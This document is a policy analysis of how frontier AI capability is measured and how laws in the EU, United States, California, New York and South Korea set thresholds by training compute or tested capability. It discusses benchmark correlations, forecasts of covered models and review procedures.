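The jump is hard to see in METR's software results. When AISI added Mythos Preview to its fit of METR's data, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. But METR's tasks were too short to measure that model well, so a larger jump might not have shown up. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.6, whose interval of 5 to 66 hours covers 3.7 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at the 4.2-month rate. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

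Newsroom America reported exponential gains from METR's November update. These gains are evidence that growth continued, but they don't show that its rate changed, because growth at the old rate would be exponential too. Capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", as Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of their post on the results.

The strongest claim of a speed-up comes from METR's study inside Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post from November, Anthropic's models have improved on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. Thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from a single jump at Mythos. The evidence against that reading comes from unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

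Some of Anthropic's speed-up probably came from catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's public models gained about 12.5 points a year on Epoch's index from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 20 a year, or 1.6 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5, and Fable 5 was level with OpenAI's best model. Without those 3 points, the later rate would be about 16 a year, close to the rate for the whole frontier. One company can therefore improve much faster while the best public score stays near its old trend.

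### How closely the measures have agreed

Epoch AI checked whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. In Epoch's summary, the median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, but another passage on the same page reverses these two figures.

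Some pairs of tests had as few as five models in common. With only five, two unrelated tests would show a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. The median correlation across many pairs is more reliable than the correlation for any one pair, but many models appear in several pairs.

The median correlation between a benchmark and Epoch's overall index was higher, at 0.90, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Some correlation is expected, because Epoch calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

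The spread of release dates also raises the correlations. METR's results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank the second above the first. To see how much this matters, suppose a score is the sum of a general ability, which two tests share, and a part that is specific to each test. If V is the variance of the general ability among the models, and N is the variance of the specific part, the correlation between the two tests is

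r = V / (V + N)

Suppose the standard deviation of the general ability is three times that of the specific part among models from the past six years. Then V is 9 times N, and r is 0.9. Among models from a single year, the general ability might vary only a third as much, which would make V equal to N and lower r to 0.5, even though the tests are the same.

A government comparing this year's models is in the second situation. If the scores follow a bell curve, two tests with a correlation of 0.9 rank a random pair of models in the same order about 86% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, they agree about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

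Training compute and the capability index can also rank models differently. Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with training compute, which is true over many years. But in a sample of 12 models from Epoch's table, released between February 2025 and April 2026, the rank correlation between compute and the index is about 0.3, too low to distinguish from chance with so few models. xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 147.1 on the index. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released nine months later, scored 149.7 with about a fiftieth of the compute. Several of the compute estimates are rough, and most leading closed models have none, so a complete table might show a stronger correlation.

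Epoch's index and METR's time horizons have agreed more closely. Aigazine, a news site, reported that Epoch's fit between them had an R² of 0.92, meaning the index accounted for 92% of the variation in METR's results. Epoch used the fit to predict horizons of 2.6 hours for Opus 4.5 and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2. METR's later figure for Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours, and Lee's comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. Much of the gap probably came from METR's new tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the predictions by the same proportion gives 4.0 and 5.4 hours, much closer to METR's figures. The two measures still moved together, but within weeks the same index score corresponded to a longer time horizon.

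### Why the next model may break the pattern

Past models improved at many things together, partly because their developers spent most of the compute on general pre-training. A developer that now puts more effort into reinforcement learning can improve some abilities much more than others. This training works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Most of the benchmarks in these comparisons also have answers that software can check, so they could continue to give similar results while all overstating progress in other work. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data, where time horizons grew much more slowly, is a possible example.

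Analysts still use the old relationships to fill gaps in the measurements. Anthropic publishes its own version of Epoch's index, with internal benchmarks added, and abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses it to estimate time horizons for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Such an estimate may be the best available when METR can't measure a model's time horizon. But it is only reliable if the new model follows the old pattern, so it can't show whether a model has improved much more at long software tasks than at everything else. Finding that out requires testing the model on longer tasks.

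## Legal thresholds set in training compute

Most laws that single out frontier models use training compute to decide who is covered, partly because developers know it in advance. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while lawmakers in the United States and South Korea chose 10²⁶.

### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act sets basic duties for all providers of general-purpose models and further duties for providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is usually the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and customers. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General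 FAQ*, developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that such a model has these capabilities, and a provider that disagrees has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold based on their capabilities.

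The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will cross it. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. A provider that expects to use 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP should therefore notify the Commission before training and explain how it made the estimate. A provider that expects to use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't have to notify the Commission, but must keep counting compute after release, because the Commission treats all the provider's later work on the model as part of the same life cycle.

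The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission couldn't enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require changes that reduce risk, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to withdraw a model.

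### How a provider can contest the classification

When a provider notifies the European Commission about a model, it can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones. If training hasn't finished, the provider can support this with forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also recommends giving details of the model's size, data and training methods. It won't accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because the law requires safeguards for models with systemic risk.

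The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision, but the provider has to notify the Commission again if the model is going to change substantially.

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This makes the fixed threshold partly relative. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have had a weak case for exemption in 2023, when few models had used more compute, but would have a much stronger case today.

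The procedure has two weaknesses. A provider benefits from low scores, so it has little reason to bring out the model's best performance, and the Commission may need to run its own tests. The Act also treats a successful challenge as an exception, but if dozens of models cross the threshold each year and most are well behind the frontier, the Commission will have to consider the same argument repeatedly.

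A model classified as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act because of its training compute may keep that classification even after it falls behind newer models. Article 52 lets providers request a reassessment after six months, but only for models that the Commission designated itself.

### When another company modifies a model

Many companies download a model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that limit is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Freshfields, if the model has systemic risk and the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the company should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is a sixth of the limit in this example.

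The one-third rule comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines and is poorly suited to newer training methods. The reinforcement learning that greatly improved OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1-Zero probably used no more than about a fifth of the compute used for pre-training. If another company had made the same improvements to a downloaded model, it would have stayed below the one-third threshold and would not have become the model's provider.

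### American and Korean thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first national compute threshold in the United States. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their training, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. The order also required the Commerce Secretary to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly.

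President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, which appeared the following month. So no published model seems to have crossed the order's main threshold while it was in force, although the order also covered planned and ongoing training.

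California and New York later used the same figure and added a revenue test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that trains one must publish basic information when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents. Companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state later amended it. The amended version closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027.

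South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The Act leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations. Under the decree, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties | Who can change the figure |
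|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological data | None | Reports on training, security and safety tests | The Commerce Secretary |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Risk framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
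| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | Risk framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The legislature |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶, plus two other conditions | None | Risk assessment and reduction, a system for handling safety incidents | The government, by decree |

The EU's threshold is one-tenth as high as the others. When the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold difference amounts to about 17 to 20 months of growth. The penalties differ even more. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $3 million for repeat violations. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The EU could fine a company $300 million if its yearly turnover is $10 billion.

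South Korea's government can change its compute threshold by amending a decree, without going back to parliament. California's Department of Technology must advise each year, starting in January 2027, on whether the definitions still fit, but only the legislature can change them. In the EU, Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a change and can extend that to six. Over those three to six months, the compute used in the largest training run would grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2.

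### How many models are over the threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 published models that it estimates were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and it couldn't rule out that another 22 were too. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so today's total is almost certainly higher.

Only nine of the 33 models have estimates in Epoch's high-precision category. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, and Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Of the other 25, six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, so an error of 20% could put any of them below the threshold.

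The legal count could also differ from Epoch's because Epoch may count one legal model as several. If OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o, for example, the two are a single model under the Commission's guidelines, but Epoch lists them separately. Epoch's list also includes video generators such as Sora, and it isn't clear whether these are general-purpose models under the Act.

The most detailed forecast for the EU threshold is by Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They first estimated how quickly the world's total computation for AI would grow. One source suggested 3.4 times a year and another 6.3 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight:

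(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1 times a year

They assumed that 40% of this computation would go into training published models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models, experiments and other work.

Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models. In data from 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of the total, and those in the next tenfold range used about 9%. They assumed that this pattern would continue, and that the largest model would use between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. Their program then drew models at random from each size range until it had used up that range's compute. They ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

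| Year | Total above 10²⁵ by year end | Total above 10²⁶ by year end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first number in each cell is the median, and the range covers 90% of the runs. The share of compute that goes to the largest model strongly affects the results, because when that share is smaller, the remaining compute can train more models of similar size.

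Kumar and Manning also found that their ranges would have contained the real counts from 2020 to 2023, but they had used data from those years to build the forecast, which weakens this support. Their medians probably underestimate the total number of models, because they relied on Epoch's database of notable models, which misses some less prominent ones. The medians may still overestimate how many models the EU will regulate, since some never reach the EU market.

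Epoch AI used the same database to make its own projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. It projected about 10 with slower investment and about 80 with faster investment. The two forecasts share much of their data, so their agreement adds little confidence in either.

When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in 2023, the largest known training run was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only four models in the database were over the EU threshold by the end of that year. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so in two years the threshold went from a fifth of the largest known run to a fiftieth.

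Better algorithms make models below the threshold more capable. Lawmakers can raise the threshold to cover fewer models, but this would exclude more of the small, capable ones.

### The dispute over the EU figure

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Epoch's list includes two models from the French company Mistral, with estimates of 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ would exclude both, which helps explain France's interest.

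Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the classification. Since Article 52 already has a rebuttal procedure, these experts presumably wanted a broader or easier one. The think tank CERRE (2025) objected more fundamentally, arguing that compute thresholds favour some technical approaches over others and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

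The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, an undated web page apparently from around August 2025, describes the threshold as "currently under review". The Commission preferred to deal with the threshold separately from its broader simplification of digital rules, and planned to brief member states in September 2025. But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

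Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes updating the threshold as a statutory duty of the Commission, but the duty applies only "when necessary" and has no deadline. The Commission also has reasons to be cautious about changing the threshold, since companies plan large training runs well in advance and need to know which rules will apply. A company that has just set up a compliance team for the old threshold also gains little from a new one.

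The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the text as of 27 July still has the 10²⁵ presumption. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendments delayed many rules for high-risk uses of AI, while the duties for the largest general-purpose models continued as planned. The threshold from 2023 was therefore still in place when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August.

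### Raising the threshold to 10²⁶

The simplest change would be to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶. This would restore the original ratio, since 10²⁶ is a fifth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. It would also match the American and Korean thresholds, so developers could check a single figure. Under the median forecast, 24 models would exceed the threshold at the end of 2026, instead of 77.

Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would offset growth in the number of covered models for about two years. The forecast is for 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, slightly more than the 77 above 10²⁵ at the end of 2026.

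A more serious problem is that the change would exclude some highly capable models. GPT-5, one of the most capable models of 2025, would fall below the threshold, based on Epoch's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI found to perform about as well as GPT-5, used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Only two of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate are above 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commission could still designate the others, but only one by one.

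### A threshold relative to the largest training run

A regulator could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. The threshold would rise as the largest run grew, and officials could plan for a steady workload. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, although the range for a single year is as wide as 7 to 35.

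Developers would need to know the threshold before they start training. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator sets the threshold for a three-month period based on the largest model that exists when the period begins. Large training runs can take longer than three months to plan and carry out, so a yearly threshold might suit developers better.

The regulator would also need to know how much compute the largest training run used, and the company that carried it out may be outside the regulator's jurisdiction. If one developer exaggerated its compute use, its competitors could be released from their duties.

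One unusually large training run would have the same effect even if everyone told the truth. If the record rose from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶. A new model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer be covered, even if it could help someone make a virus. A relative threshold is therefore suitable for choosing which new models officials should study first, but much less so for deciding whether a developer needs to guard against a particular danger, because that danger doesn't shrink when somebody else trains a larger model.

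### Combining compute with other criteria

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025) compared thresholds based on the developer (such as its size), cost (including training compute), the model's performance, and the model's effects (such as its number of users). Governor Gavin Newsom had asked a group of experts for the report after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. The experts considered compute the most attractive of the cost measures, but thought that for most purposes lawmakers should combine it with other measures. They also wanted a way to update a threshold's value and to replace the measure itself if it stops working.

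The number of models a law covers depends on how it combines its criteria. South Korea's decree requires a model to meet all of them, so fewer models qualify with each added criterion. The heavier duties in SB 53 also combine criteria this way, requiring both 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. In the EU, a model can enter the higher group through either compute or designation, so each added criterion expands the group.

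Requiring several criteria at once excludes models that used a lot of compute but pose little risk. The Commission's guidelines already do this for the broader category of general-purpose models, which generally begins at 10²³ FLOP. A weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds that figure but isn't general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. However, a developer can avoid the duties by failing just one criterion. For example, a well-funded laboratory that has trained an extremely capable model but hasn't sold anything yet would avoid SB 53's heavier duties.

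A law that applies to models meeting any one of several criteria can cover small but capable models that a compute threshold misses. For example, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. But regulators have to measure something else for each added criterion. The number of users is known only after release, which is too late for duties that should apply during training.

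The European Commission has said it could adjust the current threshold, add new ones, or both. It could, for example, require developers to notify it of every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, but reserve the full duties for models above a higher threshold or with better test results. Under the median forecast for the end of 2026, the Commission would be notified of 77 models, 24 of them above 10²⁶ FLOP. But its power under Article 51 only covers the thresholds and the related benchmarks and indicators, so creating a lighter set of duties would probably require amending the Act itself.

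### Rules for companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the law should apply to companies that spend very large amounts on developing AI. They suggested yearly research and development spending of about $1 billion as a possible starting point.

A threshold based on company spending would solve several of the problems with counting compute. A company couldn't avoid its duties by training a large teacher model and releasing only the student, or by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, because all of that compute would count as spending. Accountants already audit company spending, but nobody independently audits training compute. The rules could also cover what a company does with models it never releases, and company-wide matters such as security and the treatment of employees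 who report dangers.

The California Report found general thresholds based on a developer's size mostly undesirable in the current AI industry. A large company may do nothing dangerous with AI, and a small one may build a very capable model. A threshold based on AI spending handles the first problem better than one based on headcount or total revenue. It helps less with the second, because distillation and better algorithms keep reducing the cost of building a model as capable as last year's best.

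A spending threshold would also need updating. If AI budgets keep growing, a $1 billion threshold will cover more companies each year, just as a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold covers more models. Companies could divide the work among separate firms to stay below it, although a law can count affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue. A foreign developer's accounts may be as hard to check as its training compute.

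Rules that apply to companies must still specify which of their models need testing. Otherwise, a company releasing a small translation model would have to test whether it could help someone build biological weapons. SB 53 uses revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties and training compute to decide which models those duties cover. But a distilled model trained with much less than 10²⁶ operations can fall below the compute threshold, however large the company that made it.

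## Legal thresholds set in measured capability

A small model distilled from a larger one can be very capable and still fall below every compute threshold. Lawmakers can cover such models by basing legal consequences on tests of the model itself. The United States has been trying this for hacking ability since June 2026. The EU can also use capability to classify models that fall below its compute threshold.

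### The American cyber benchmark

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department intelligence agency, decides which models are over the threshold, but must first consult several other officials, including the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

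Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. They may get a model well before the public does, so the period can end well before public release, although press reports often describe it as the 30 days before general release. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

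The developer of a model over the threshold takes on no legal duty, because the scheme is voluntary and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a virus but was poor at finding software flaws wouldn't qualify. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, researchers at a Washington think tank, recommends adding chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research.

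Developers may feel less free to refuse than the order implies. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Access was off for 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites these events to argue that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The events are good evidence of pressure on developers but say little about how the threshold works, because both decisions came before the benchmark and the framework were due.

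### What the August framework made public

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline but published none of it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration showed a draft to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then went over the final version with a larger group of companies at the White House. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

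Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Officials from several agencies would share the work.

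If the leaked definition is accurate, the threshold excludes a model whose developer plans to publish it for anyone to download, even if a closed model with the same hacking score is covered. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid burdening open developers, but it is hard to justify on security grounds, because a company can restrict a closed model that turns out to be dangerous after release, while nobody can recall the copies of an open one. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Some companies that make open models dislike it too, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

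The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same on 13 October.

### How much of the test needs to be secret

Keeping a benchmark secret protects it from the kind of contamination that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but accepts that secrecy has another benefit for hacking tests: if the tasks were public, hostile governments could work out which attacks American agencies can and can't detect.

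The main drawback of classifying the benchmark is that mistakes are harder to find. Epoch AI found errors in many FrontierMath problems even after expert mathematicians had vetted them. A classified benchmark with as many errors could put models on the wrong side of the threshold for years. The NSA helps design the test, and its director applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside party with the right expertise can catch errors. Hickok adds that the order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress.

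Officials could keep the tasks secret and still announce which kinds of attack count and roughly how well a model has to perform. De Mooy compares the benchmark with export controls on encryption, for which the government published the limit in bits but kept its assessment methods classified. A civilian agency can protect test questions too. NIST already runs a testing programme on data that it withholds from developers, as Kelley (2026) reported in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

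One argument for hiding the threshold itself is that developers could otherwise aim just below it. This argument would be stronger if the tests were compulsory. In a voluntary scheme, developers that want to avoid a review can withhold their models. A secret threshold mostly affects developers that are willing to cooperate, because they can't plan for a review without asking the government whether their model qualifies.

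De Mooy proposes a public screen, based on compute or capability, to tell developers whether to expect the classified tests. The review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. Each year the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and none of these measures would reveal a test question.

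The Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations, though government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. But they already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so their independence from the agency whose test they were checking would be less clear.

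The White House hasn't publicly answered these proposals in detail. It declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The official's remark about not broadcasting unclassified material is the closest to a defence of the policy, but it leaves unclear what harm publishing the framework would do.

### Designation in the EU

The EU presumes that models above its compute threshold pose systemic risk. Below the threshold, the European Commission has to make the case itself, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act:

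| Kind of evidence | Annex XIII criteria |
|---|---|
| What went into the model | Number of parameters; quality or size of the training data; training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use |
| What the model can do | Types of input and output; benchmark results; ability to learn new tasks; autonomy; access to tools |
| How widely people use it | Reach in the EU market; number of registered users |

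Only the middle row is about capability. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and a popular model could reach that number without being unusually capable. The annex gives no weights or passing scores, so European developers can read the criteria, unlike their American counterparts, but can't calculate whether their model qualifies.

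This flexibility is useful for models that the compute threshold classifies unreliably. DeepSeek V4 Pro took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a small counting error could put it on either side of the threshold. The Commission could designate the model based on its test results without settling the exact compute figure.

The Commission can begin this process on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and the relevant facts. After informing the board that represents the member states, the Commission can then demand documents from the provider or evaluate the model itself. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model.

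There is no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below the compute threshold. Its 2025 guidelines explain its power to do so but don't name any model designated that way. An unofficial claim that the Commission has designated three models is unconfirmed. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should eventually appear there.

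### How large a change leads to new tests

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, details when an improved version of a model with systemic risk requires new tests. The AI Act itself doesn't give a figure. Companies can choose to sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but Meta declined to do so.

A signatory has to set its own trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life, and describe and justify them in its safety framework. It can base them on time, training compute, stages of development, wider user access, or more computing power or tools when the model runs. If an incident or the lighter tests suggest a larger risk, the signatory has to look more closely.

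The Code requires a company to do a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The company has to repeat the assessment if there are reasonable grounds to think that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It also has to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for a model that hasn't changed.

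A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause serious harm.

The result depends heavily on the margin allowed for chance differences. Suppose a company compares two equally capable models on ten independent benchmarks, and the newer model passes a comparison if it doesn't outscore the older one. On each benchmark, the newer model has about a 50% chance of scoring higher by luck, so with no margin it would pass all ten only about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). Allowing a margin of two standard errors on each benchmark raises that chance to about 79%. But on a 100-task benchmark where both models score about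 70%, that margin is 13 points, which is large enough to hide a real gain. Larger benchmarks would let the company use a smaller margin.

### From fixed ratios to company judgement

Some companies used to decide when to run new tests by how much effective compute had grown, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind's first framework, published days before the Seoul summit in May 2024, aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase. From October 2024, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment when effective compute had risen fourfold since the last model it had assessed that way, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

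If the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic progress triples its effect each year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. A fourfold increase then takes six to seven months, and a sixfold increase takes eight to nine. These triggers therefore required about one or two full assessments a year.

Whether a model counts as a fourfold increase can depend on how the company converts a better training method into compute, which makes the ratio less objective than it looks. For example, the reinforcement learning that probably turned GPT-4o into o1 brought large gains with little extra compute. Anthropic's six-month rule would have caught such a gain eventually, but possibly months after the model had changed.

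Anthropic no longer uses the fourfold trigger. Under the policy that took effect in February 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a model that it considers, by its own standard, significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must also explain publicly how the new model changes the analysis.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also relies on judgement. It applies to every new frontier model the company plans to release, but to smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. This is a practical problem because the company has to do some testing to find out whether the increase is significant. The Code of Practice handles this better by requiring light tests at points fixed in advance.

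Fixed intervals are easier for outsiders to check than judgements about capability. A regulator can see that a company missed a six-month deadline, but it needs test results to show that the company was wrong to call an improvement minor. The best rule probably combines light tests at set intervals with full tests when the results rise by more than the margin of error.

### Results that come too late

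A company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but it can't test the finished model until training ends. A capability threshold is therefore poorly suited to duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the model against theft. The company can test unfinished versions, but a later version may be more capable, as AISI found with Mythos Preview.

Officials running the American scheme seem to have chosen accuracy over early warning. According to Axios, they encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. The reviewed model will then be more like the final product, but the developer will have less time to fix any problems reviewers find. The think tank researchers in Rosen and O'Brien's article warn that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short periods companies gave them.

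Employees may also use a model long before its release, and some models are never released. One of those researchers wants the NSA to test internal models, since a company might keep its most capable model in-house to speed up its own research. Limiting employees' access during the government's review wouldn't help if the company had already been using the model for months.

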